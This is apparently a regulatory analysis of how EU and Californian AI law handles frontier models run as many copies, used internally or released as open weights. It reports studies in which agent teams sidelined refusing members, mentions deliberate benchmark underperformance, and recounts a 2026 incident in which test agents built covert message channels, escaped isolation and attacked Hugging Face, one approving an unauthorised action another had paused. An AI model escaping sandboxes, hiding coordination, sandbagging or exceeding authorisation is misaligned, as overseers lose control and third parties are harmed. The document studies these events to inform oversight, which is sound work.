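The threshold could also move automatically. Erben and colleagues discuss setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have included GPT-4.5 but not GPT-4o. Hooker would tie the threshold to a percentile of the models released each year. Either rule would make planning harder, because a company's duties would depend on what its competitors did. Under the first rule, a leading developer could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

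The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Revised guidelines could not change it, because the figure is in the Act itself. The July 2026 amendments did not change it, and *Beyond Training*, dated 10 September 2026, lists it as still in force. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act, so one adopted after 10 September would ordinarily take effect in mid-December at the earliest.

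### Measuring capability directly

The Joint Research Centre also commissioned a method for identifying high-impact capabilities from test results. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) start with varied benchmarks, such as GPQA-diamond for advanced science and HumanEval for short programs. Scores on such tests tend to rise and fall together, since a model that is good at science questions is usually good at mathematics too. They then use principal components analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. The regulator chooses a reference model and uses it to set the score that counts as high-impact.

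Better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can all raise a benchmark score, while a count of training operations misses much of their effect. However, nobody can test a model before it exists, so regulators cannot use a benchmark to learn in advance that a powerful model is coming. A developer could also make its model underperform on purpose, and Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss ways to prevent this. A benchmark also stops separating the leading models once they all get nearly every question right, so the method needs an update every six months.

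A model's general capability score does not show whether the model is dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a second trigger based on tests for particular harms. To limit the cost, regulators would reserve the most demanding tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. This trigger would work better for some harms than for others, because tests of cyberattack skills are fairly mature but tests of harmful manipulation are at an early stage.

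Perplexity, another way of expressing loss, would be a simpler measure. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

Perplexity tracks capability better than compute does when a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train, because the model's perplexity falls even though its compute does not rise. But perplexity does not measure what a model can achieve with more computation at inference, and it may leave out most of the effect of reinforcement learning.

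A legal threshold based on perplexity could therefore encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning. A company whose model was just short of the threshold could keep improving the model at writing software or planning attacks without making it any better at predicting text.

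## What do duties attached to a model constrain when it runs as many copies?

All copies of a model share the same weights, so a duty to test or correct the weights covers every copy. The duties in both laws do much less to constrain how many copies run, what they can access and how they work together. According to *Beyond Training*, the EU's compute threshold does not address inference, the stage at which copies run.

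### From one training run to 116,000 copies

The chips that train a model can run it afterwards. Take the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days for a total of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training takes about 6N operations per token for a model with N parameters, so a cluster that gets through D tokens in T seconds performs 6 × N × D ÷ T operations a second. A copy that writes r tokens a second needs 2 × N × r. Dividing the cluster's speed by the needs of one copy gives:

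Copies = (6 × N × D ÷ T) ÷ (2 × N × r) = 3 × D ÷ (T × r)

At 50 tokens a second, which is far faster than anyone reads, the example works out as:

3 × (1.5 × 10^13) ÷ (7,776,000 × 50) ≈ 116,000 copies

The number of copies depends only on how many tokens the cluster processed in training, how long training took and how fast each copy writes, because the number of parameters cancels out. Together, the copies would write about 500 billion tokens a day.

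Each of the 116,000 copies in this calculation is a stream of text with its own instructions, tools and history, and about a hundred copies would share each set of weights loaded in the cluster. One set takes up 800 gigabytes, so the cluster's 11,700 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold at most 1,170 sets, even if they stored nothing else. Operators can run many more copies than that by batching, in which the chips read the weights from memory once and use them to advance many streams at the same time.

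The figure of 116,000 also assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, as they did in training, but they are usually less efficient at inference. In training, the chips process long stretches of text in parallel, but a copy writes one token at a time, and the chips have to read the weights again for each step. Unless the batch is large, they spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. The number of copies falls in proportion to the speed, to about 29,000 at 10 per cent of peak and about 12,000 at 4 per cent. Long prompts reduce it further, because the chips have to process those too.

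The law counts the model's training compute, which is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP whether the provider runs one copy or 116,000. A model above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would likewise have the same duties under SB 53 at either scale.

### What each duty acts on

Some duties concern the weights, while others concern the company's paperwork or how it deploys the model. The table lists the main ones. The entries for the EU's risk duties draw on the Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

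| Duty | What it acts on | Does every copy inherit the effect? | Does it change with the number of copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: documentation and training summary | The company's records | One set of documents describes all copies | No |
| EU: copyright policy | The choice of training data | Yes | No |
| EU: notification | The company | It has no direct effect on copies | No |
| EU: evaluation | The weights, in the set-ups tested | Yes, in similar set-ups | Not by any fixed rule |
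| EU: assessing and mitigating systemic risk | The weights, the company and the deployment | Changes to the weights, yes; filters, only where an operator runs them | Partly, because the Code lists user numbers and parallel running as sources of risk |
| EU: reporting serious incidents | The deployment | Only if the provider then corrects the weights | No, but more copies can cause more incidents |
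| EU: cybersecurity | Stored weights and infrastructure | Yes, while the provider controls the weights | There are more storage locations to protect |
| California: transparency report | The company | One report describes all copies | No |
| California: risk framework (large developers) | The company, and whatever it promises to do | It depends on the promise | Only if the company writes that in |
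| California: summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | Deployment inside the company | They have no direct effect on copies | Not by any fixed rule |
| California: reporting critical safety incidents | The deployment | Only if the developer then corrects the weights | No, but more copies can cause more incidents |
| California: honest statements and whistleblower protection | The company | They have no direct effect on copies | No |

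The number of copies affects incident reporting because a flaw that one copy rarely shows will turn up often among thousands. The Code lets signatories add similar incidents to the report on the first one if they occur within that report's deadline. This suits identical copies, since a single flaw could cause hundreds of similar incidents in a week. But the AI Office would still need to know the number of incidents to judge how serious the flaw is, and the Code's list of report contents includes the resulting harm and the affected group but not the number of copies.

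One phrase in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) depends on the amount of use. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The statute does not define "extensively", so a company could reasonably set the threshold at a hundred copies or a hundred thousand.

### One test and one correction for every copy

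The great strength of rules attached to a model is that one evaluation of its weights provides evidence about every copy. A hospital that hires a thousand doctors, by contrast, has to check a thousand sets of qualifications. Evaluating one set of weights is feasible for the Commission's small evaluation unit, which could never inspect 116,000 different systems.

Corrections work the same way. Suppose testers find that the model explains how to make a nerve agent if someone disguises the question as a safety exercise. The provider can train the model further until it refuses, then load the new weights on its servers, which corrects every copy it runs there. Copies that other companies run from their own files will keep the flaw until those companies replace the files.

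Copies of a model have identical weights but different instructions, tools and histories, so a test of one copy covers the others only to the extent that their circumstances resemble the test. For example, a copy that can spend money may do things that never came up when testers had the model answer questions.

Running more copies also calls for a more precise test. If a failure happens once in a million tasks, one copy that completes 100 tasks a day would fail about once every 27 years. At the same rate, 116,000 copies would together fail about 12 times a day.

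Suppose testers run 1,000 tasks and see no failures. They can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, which would allow nearly 35,000 failures a day across all the copies. That result might therefore justify running one copy but not 116,000. Confirming a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tasks without a failure. Neither law sets a minimum number of trials, let alone one that rises with the number of copies.

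### Shared flaws

Failures in identical copies also tend to happen together. Suppose each of 1,000 clerks has a 1 per cent chance of paying a certain kind of fraudulent invoice. If a fraudster sends one to all of them, about ten will pay. If the clerks are instead 1,000 copies of a model with a flaw that one in a hundred such invoices triggers, usually none will pay, but once in a hundred times all of them will. The average loss is the same, but the copies' worst loss is about a hundred times the clerks' typical loss.

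This is an extreme case, because chance and different instructions will make some copies behave differently. But it shows why a second copy is a weak check on the first. If a copy overlooks an error because of something in its weights, a reviewer with the same weights may well overlook it too.

Shared flaws can also do damage even when no single failure is noticeable. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. Each conversation might have little effect, but across millions of users the same slant could influence public opinion. They make similar arguments about gender stereotypes in stories and about a model that treats American customs as normal everywhere.

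A model does not need to be especially capable to cause these harms, so some models that cause them will be below the systemic-risk tier. Röttger and colleagues think wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they consider it almost certain that wide use is already causing harm, whereas experts disagree about how likely the dangers of frontier capabilities are.

### No limit on numbers, resources or coordination

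Neither law limits how many copies of a model a company may run, what money, tools or permissions those copies hold, or how they coordinate.

Suppose a provider has evaluated its model, secured the weights and filed every document on time. It then gives each of 20,000 copies a payment account holding $5,000, so copies running on the same weights control $100 million in total. Neither law would require the provider to get permission. The change might oblige it to reassess the model's risks, and the Commission could restrict the model if an evaluation raised serious concern. A large developer in California could also set a limit in its own framework, and SB 53 would then require it to comply with that limit.

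Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a simple cap on the number of copies. The number alone is a poor measure of risk, because a million copies that translate menus are less dangerous than ten that control a power station. Operators could also get around a cap by running fewer, faster copies. And even without a cap, other laws, such as those on banking, competition and computer crime, still apply to the people and companies that use the copies.

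Coordination is harder to dismiss, because it creates dangers that a single copy cannot pose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks with tools, often over many steps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others and grows, and leaks of sensitive information between agents that should be kept apart. It argues that tests of single agents cannot predict these failures.

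Groups may also have abilities that their members lack. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that teams of agents exploited real software vulnerabilities substantially more often than single agents did. Jones and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker could combine two models, each safe alone, to do harmful tasks that neither could do reliably.

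*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) takes this idea further, arguing that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent has it. If so, compute thresholds could miss it. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would have used 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the EU presumption would not apply to any of them. The Commission adds up the compute of several models when a company merges their weights, but models that work as a team remain separate.

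### Experiments with teams of agents

Two experiments from 2026 compared a single agent with a team of agents that all ran on the same model. They come from overlapping groups of researchers, several of them at Anthropic, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting jobs based on enforcement actions by US federal agencies. In one, a regional bank wanted to grow and make more profit. The lender Countrywide Financial had achieved this through discriminatory lending and paid $335 million to settle the case. In the team version, agents in the roles of managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a joint proposal. The single agent received a list of the same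 roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing its own proposal.

An AI grader scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from those Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams, while teams did better on the business goals. Single agents refused the job more often, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, a gap of 2.27 points remained. On a task about selling painkillers, for instance, single agents scored 5.16 and teams 3.42. Human raters who scored 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin found the same gap, though their scores agreed only moderately with the grader's.

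The emails show how a safeguard in the weights can fail in a group. Some agents refused to take part, but the others stopped writing to them and carried on, so the final proposal rarely reflected the refusal. A test of one copy would have correctly recorded that the model sometimes refuses such work, but that result would not reliably predict what the team delivers.

Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the cause and for remedies. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions told them to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average,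 so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

A single agent wrote the whole program in one version. In the other, a project manager split the work among eight programmers who could not message one another. All nine ran on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models:

| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team against single agent |
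|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 59 percentage points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 36 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 35 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower |

For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the drop means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. Yet it had the smallest gap of the five on another task. An operator therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on different work.

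The main cause was diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each assume that someone else will help. Each programming agent kept to its own part, and agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. When they did find a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as someone else's job. This is partly a side effect of good training, since developers want agents to stay within their instructions.

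Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy on the sepsis task was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent responsibility for meeting them and authority to change any agent's code. Teams organised this way were about as safe as single agents. The weights did not change, so the improvement came entirely from how the operator arranged the copies.

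The experiments show that a model can behave acceptably as one copy and much worse as several. But the tasks made it impossible to meet both goals, which is the situation most likely to expose a difference, and Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model shows the gap. Nine agents are also far fewer than 116,000.

Ashery and colleagues studied larger groups using a naming game, in which pairs of agents repeatedly try to choose the same name for something until a convention spreads through the population. They found that the population can develop a strong collective bias even when the agents show none individually, and that small, determined minorities can overturn an established convention, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that compete for resources, pass work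 along a chain or make decisions together. They report that such groups reproduce familiar failures of human societies without being told to.

### Whether EU law already requires tests of many copies

The wording of the EU AI Act gives a good argument against reading a provider's duties as covering the model one copy at a time. The duty to assess systemic risks in *Article 55* covers "their sources" and the model's use. A provider that plans to run 116,000 copies can hardly assess the risks of that use by considering only one.

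*Recital 110* of the EU AI Act supports this broader reading. It says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and that the model's autonomy, access to tools and method of distribution also influence them. It mentions the effects of interaction, chain reactions that could harm an entire city, and the risk of models "making copies of themselves".

The passage on self-replication concerns a model that copies itself, for instance by sending its weights to a rented server and starting them there. It does not concern a company that deliberately starts 100,000 copies. Self-replication is dangerous because the number of copies would no longer depend on the provider's decisions, although it would still depend on hardware. At two bytes per weight, each new set of the example model's weights would need at least ten H100s to run on. The passage is also in a recital, which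 helps courts interpret the articles but cannot create a duty by itself.

The Code of Practice is more explicit. The final text of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists "colluding" with other AI models or systems, miscoordination and conflict among the tendencies that can cause systemic risk. It also lists parallelisation, interactions with other AI, and the numbers of business users and end-users as sources of risk. Signatories must analyse the relevant sources when they identify a model's systemic risks, then develop scenarios and estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk.

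Some of the Code's rules on evaluation come close to requiring group tests. Evaluations must match the software and tools that the provider expects people to use with the model. A test of one copy does not match a planned product in which nine copies share a job. Evaluators must also match the skill of a realistic attacker, and Zhu and colleagues' finding suggests that a good attacker would use a team. A signatory must update its Model Report if a material change in the model's use undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Going from a few hundred copies to 100,000 could be such a change.

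However, the Code applies to models, not to the AI systems that companies build from them, though signatories must consider foreseeable systems. It lists collusion and parallelisation as potential sources of risk but prescribes no test for either. It also treats a risk as systemic only if the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The political slant that Röttger and colleagues describe would probably not qualify, because an ordinary model could have it too.

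The Code says little about scale, as its exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models shows. A signatory can skip outside evaluation of a new model if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than one already shown to be safe. The number of copies is not one of the listed conditions. A signatory planning to run the new model at a hundred times the scale would have to recognise for itself that this created a materially different scenario, or gave other grounds to think the risk was higher.

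I think the Code obliges signatories to consider what many copies of a model might do together, and to test teams of copies if they expect customers to use such teams. It does not clearly oblige anyone to test a large population of copies. A signatory that analysed the risk of collusion without testing for it, and evaluated its model one copy at a time, could reasonably argue that it had complied, but whether that is enough will depend on the AI Office.

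Current practice seems to favour the narrower reading. Srinivasan and colleagues write that the behaviour instilled by safety training is evaluated with a single agent and a single user. California's SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report as part of a system card, the document in which companies usually describe a new model's tests. The law does not require the card to include any test with more than one copy of the model.

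*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents in the configuration that people will use and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment, because some failures take time to develop and spread. Such a test would take relatively little compute. Running 1,000 copies of the example model for a week at 50 tokens a second would take about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the model's training compute. Running all 116,000 copies for a full day would take about 1 per cent. Simulating the customers, markets and other companies' agents that the copies would meet outside the test would be much harder, and a provider may not know how its customers will arrange the copies.

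## Do the rules cover models used only inside the company that trained them?

California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use, but it only requires large developers to assess the risk of a catastrophe and send the state confidential summaries. The EU's duties apply to models on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether they cover a model that its developer never releases. The question gained practical importance in July 2026, when copies of an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems.

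### What a developer can do before release

When training ends, a developer has the new model's weights and the chips that trained it, but the model has no customers yet. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples runs 10,000 copies on its own work for 90 days before releasing it. Together, the copies would do almost 2,500 years of continuous work, using less than a tenth as much compute as the training run.

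A company might use copies of its own model internally to write software, look for security flaws or do AI research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) says that whether the rules cover internal use matters most for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because this often happens inside the company. A flawed internal model could also pass on its flaws by writing code or training data for its successor.

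Customers and outside researchers cannot report problems in a model they cannot access, so officials depend on the developer to notice and report them.

### How EU duties could reach an internal model

Article 55 of the AI Act binds providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. Read on their own, these rules do not cover a model used only inside the company that trained it, however many copies the company runs.

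Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. On this reading, a company that uses an unreleased model to screen job applicants in the EU has placed that model on the market, even though it hasn't supplied the model to anyone.

The provider's duties also cover a staff-only version made from the same pre-training run as a model the company already sells, because the lifecycle rule treats the two as legally one model.

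| Internal use of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Likely position under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Researchers test a prototype and then discard it | Outside the Act, as research before placing on the market |
| Staff use a new version of a model already on sale | Covered, because it is the same model |
| An unreleased model screens job applicants in the EU | Covered, because it affects their rights |
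| An unreleased model checks every answer a public chatbot gives | Covered, if the check is essential to the service |
| An unreleased model, pre-trained separately, does AI research | Unclear |

AI research is the hardest case because the answer depends so much on how "essential" is interpreted. A company could argue that it would have developed its next product without the internal model, only more slowly. That argument becomes less convincing as copies of the model do more of the work. If they wrote most of the code and training data for the next model, the company would struggle to show that it could have developed it without them.

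### The dispute over the research exclusion

Andrš concludes that companies cannot assume the AI Act exempts models they use only internally. Matteo Pistillo, who has examined the arguments on both sides, also finds several ways the Act could apply to internal deployment, but he thinks its exception for scientific research and development seriously complicates the question.

The timing of the EU's duties supports a narrow reading of the exclusion. Article 52 can require notification before training ends. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, according to the Commission, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk runs from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. If the exclusion covered everything a company did before release, these early duties would apply to almost nothing. But this argument is weaker for a model the company never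 intends to release, because no later sale will make the company a provider.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. One practical argument for the exclusion is that researchers can hardly complete a full risk assessment of every prototype before they know whether it works.

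The exception for real-world testing might also bring internal models under the Act. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a deliberate trial better than an escape from a laboratory test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argued in MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

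The Commission told MLex that internal use, including tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty. He said the EU would need to update the Act if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape from tests.

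He is right about the uncertainty. Before running thousands of copies of an internal model, a developer has to decide whether to assess its risks, and a ruling after an accident comes too late to inform that decision. A broad exclusion would also give companies a reason to keep their most capable models in-house, where they could run as many copies as their chips allowed without duties under Article 55.

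### What California requires for internal use

SB 53 avoids most of this argument because it defines a frontier model by its training compute, regardless of whether anyone outside the company can use it. A large frontier developer's published framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must specifically address the risk that a model will circumvent oversight mechanisms, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

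The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months by default, but it can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office in writing. The law does not specify what a summary must contain. The developer does not have to send the full assessment or report how many copies of a model it runs, what tasks they perform or what permissions they hold.

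A company might therefore report in its summary that it considered whether its research agents could disable their monitoring and judged the risk low. The Office would not necessarily learn whether the company was running a hundred agents or a hundred thousand.

The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose their internal-use assessments, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote as one of the changes they made to address opposition.

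The public can learn a little about internal use from the published frameworks, and perhaps from the annual incident summaries, because the incident report form includes a question about internal use. But neither would reveal a risk that a developer had identified in a quarterly assessment if it had not yet caused a reportable incident.

Secrecy has some justification, because a detailed account of how a model might evade its monitoring could help an attacker or another developer's model do the same. But it also prevents outside experts from checking the developer's reasoning, and the state has to check it using only a summary.

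### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July incident began with safety tests in which OpenAI measured how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the models as agents in environments that were supposed to isolate them from the internet.

An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

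The agents were meant to work separately, but during training runs in May some had discovered they could leave one another messages on an internal service that supplied software packages. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and unauthorised internet access late that month, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp their significance. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

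By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for answers to their test. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July.

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents divided the work, passed on what they found and built on one another's progress. OpenAI concludes that by pooling work and computing power across separate tests, the agents achieved far more than any one of them might have alone.

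Srinivasan and colleagues described this group effect, but here it occurred on a company's own computers and nobody had set up a team. The messages also show agents influencing one another's judgement. One agent recognised that an action against Hugging Face would be unauthorised and paused, but another then approved it and set a six-minute deadline.

In response, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, which it could do because it controlled the files and the chips. It also delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs.

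### Which duties the intrusion engaged

If the AI Act covers the research model, several Article 55 duties applied to the intrusion. OpenAI had to assess and mitigate the risk of losing control of the model, and there had been warning signs since May. It also had to secure its infrastructure, yet agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the deadline would have been 25 July.

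The duty to evaluate models complicates the case, because developers may have to test a model without safeguards, as OpenAI was doing, to match what a realistic attacker could do. The law therefore encourages a dangerous activity for good reasons, and developers have to contain the danger by meeting their security and risk duties.

Whether those duties applied depends on the research model's legal status. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that they apply once a model is on the market, and that this one never was. If it came from the same pre-training run as a model OpenAI sold in the EU, the duties would probably cover it under the lifecycle rule. Otherwise, the Commission would have to show that OpenAI's internal use of the model was essential to its products or affected people's rights in the EU.

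A case based only on GPT-5.6 Sol would be easier to make, because the research exclusion no longer covers tests of a model once it is on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. But such a case would leave out the model that caused most of the damage.

Other incidents suggest that the Commission does not consider everything that happens in testing exempt. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. OpenAI did file a report after its agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board for two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The filing does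 not settle whether the law required a report, and the Commission would not say when it received the one OpenAI filed.

The closest match in SB 53 is the framework duty. If training the research model took more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI's framework had to address the risk of such a model evading oversight during internal use, and OpenAI had to do what it promised there. OpenAI also had to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

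The state said the duty to report critical safety incidents did not apply. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. After the wiki incident, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events, and called for broader laws.

### The Commission's inquiries

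Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In August, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

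They asked about external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use the models, and whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies further requests. On 9 October the European Commission convened its Scientific Panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, monitoring and recursive self-improvement.

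Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. The answer could help determine whether the EU has jurisdiction, as well as how much harm was done. If the agents obtained personal data about people in the EU, for example, the Commission could argue that the internal use had affected those people's rights. That argument would stretch a test that seems to have been written for ordinary business processes.

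On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Its sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the research exemption. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Commission's power to fine model providers began only after the Hugging Face intrusion, so OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what happened in July. The Commission could more easily pursue failures that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company did not correct.

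A recall would also achieve little against a model that has no outside users. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, told Soares that a provider can always claim to have shut down one model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could demand instead, such as restricting internet access until the company fixes the problem. Such a restriction would apply directly to the internal copies, whether or not the company planned to sell the model.

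## What can the rules do about copies the developer does not control?

Both laws place most of their duties on a model's developer, so they work best when the developer also runs the copies. It can correct or switch off copies on its own machines within hours. If a customer hosts the copies, the developer depends on the contract and the customer's cooperation to do the same. Once anyone can download the weights, neither the developer nor a regulator can get them back, so the rules on an open-weight model have most of their effect before its release.

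### Who can update or stop a running copy

American companies generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains, and people use GPT or Claude through an app without having a copy of the model. The developer can load corrected weights, add a filter, close a customer's account or shut down the service.

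A developer may also let a cloud company host its model, or copy the weights onto the computers of a customer such as a bank, which might want its data never to leave the building. The European Commission counts both arrangements as placing the model on the market, so the developer has a provider's duties, but somebody else operates the machines. The developer can send a corrected version or end the licence, but it then depends on the host to act. Neither law requires the developer to encrypt the weights and make the host request a new key every day, though this would give it more control, because copies would stop working soon after it withheld the key.

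The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and delete the old one from its own page, but people who already have the old file can keep using it. The example model's 800-gigabyte file takes less than two hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection, so there may be thousands of copies by the time someone finds a serious flaw.

| Who hosts the copies | Who can update them | Who can stop them | Likely effect of an EU recall |
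|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer | Copies serving the EU stop quickly |
| A cloud company or customer, under contract | The host, usually with files from the developer | The host, or the developer if it has a technical lock | Copies stop if the host cooperates or the developer can make it do so |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Whoever holds the file | Whoever holds the file | The provider stops offering the file, but existing copies can keep running |

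### Open-weight models in the systemic-risk tier

The AI Act's open-source exemption frees a provider from the two documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. To qualify, according to the European Commission's guidelines, a provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence limited to research does not qualify, nor does one that makes companies pay once they have many users. The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions.

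The open-source exemption ends when a model enters the systemic-risk tier. The guidelines justify the exemption partly by noting that openly released models are already transparent, but transparency alone does not make a dangerous model safe. The provider of an open model in this tier therefore has the same duties as the provider of a closed one, although it can do much less to fulfil some of them after release.

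A provider that releases a model's weights can evaluate the model beforehand as thoroughly as any other company, provided its testers assume that attackers will have the weights and can train away refusals. But the duty to mitigate risk continues throughout the model's life, and the provider can't add new safeguards to copies on other people's computers. It also has no logs of what those copies do, so it may learn of a serious incident from the news.

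Deciding whether and how to publish the weights is therefore the provider's most important safety measure. Mondaq reports that the EU's guidance on systemic risk suggests giving access in stages, vetting users, providing access only through the developer's servers, and limiting release of the weights. A company could serve a model itself for six months, fix the flaws that users find, and then publish the corrected weights. It would find many ordinary faults while it could still correct every copy, but it would not find every danger, since some attacks require the weights.

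Meta's Llama 3 405B is an open-weight model well above the 10^25 threshold, but little is publicly known about its compliance in 2026. Because the model is older, Meta has until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines do not require providers to retrain such older models if that would be a disproportionate burden, and retraining would not change the copies people have already downloaded. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, so the Commission expects it to explain how its own measures meet the Act's requirements. The Commission did not name the companies that received its information requests in August 2026, so it is unclear from them whether Meta has had to account for this model.

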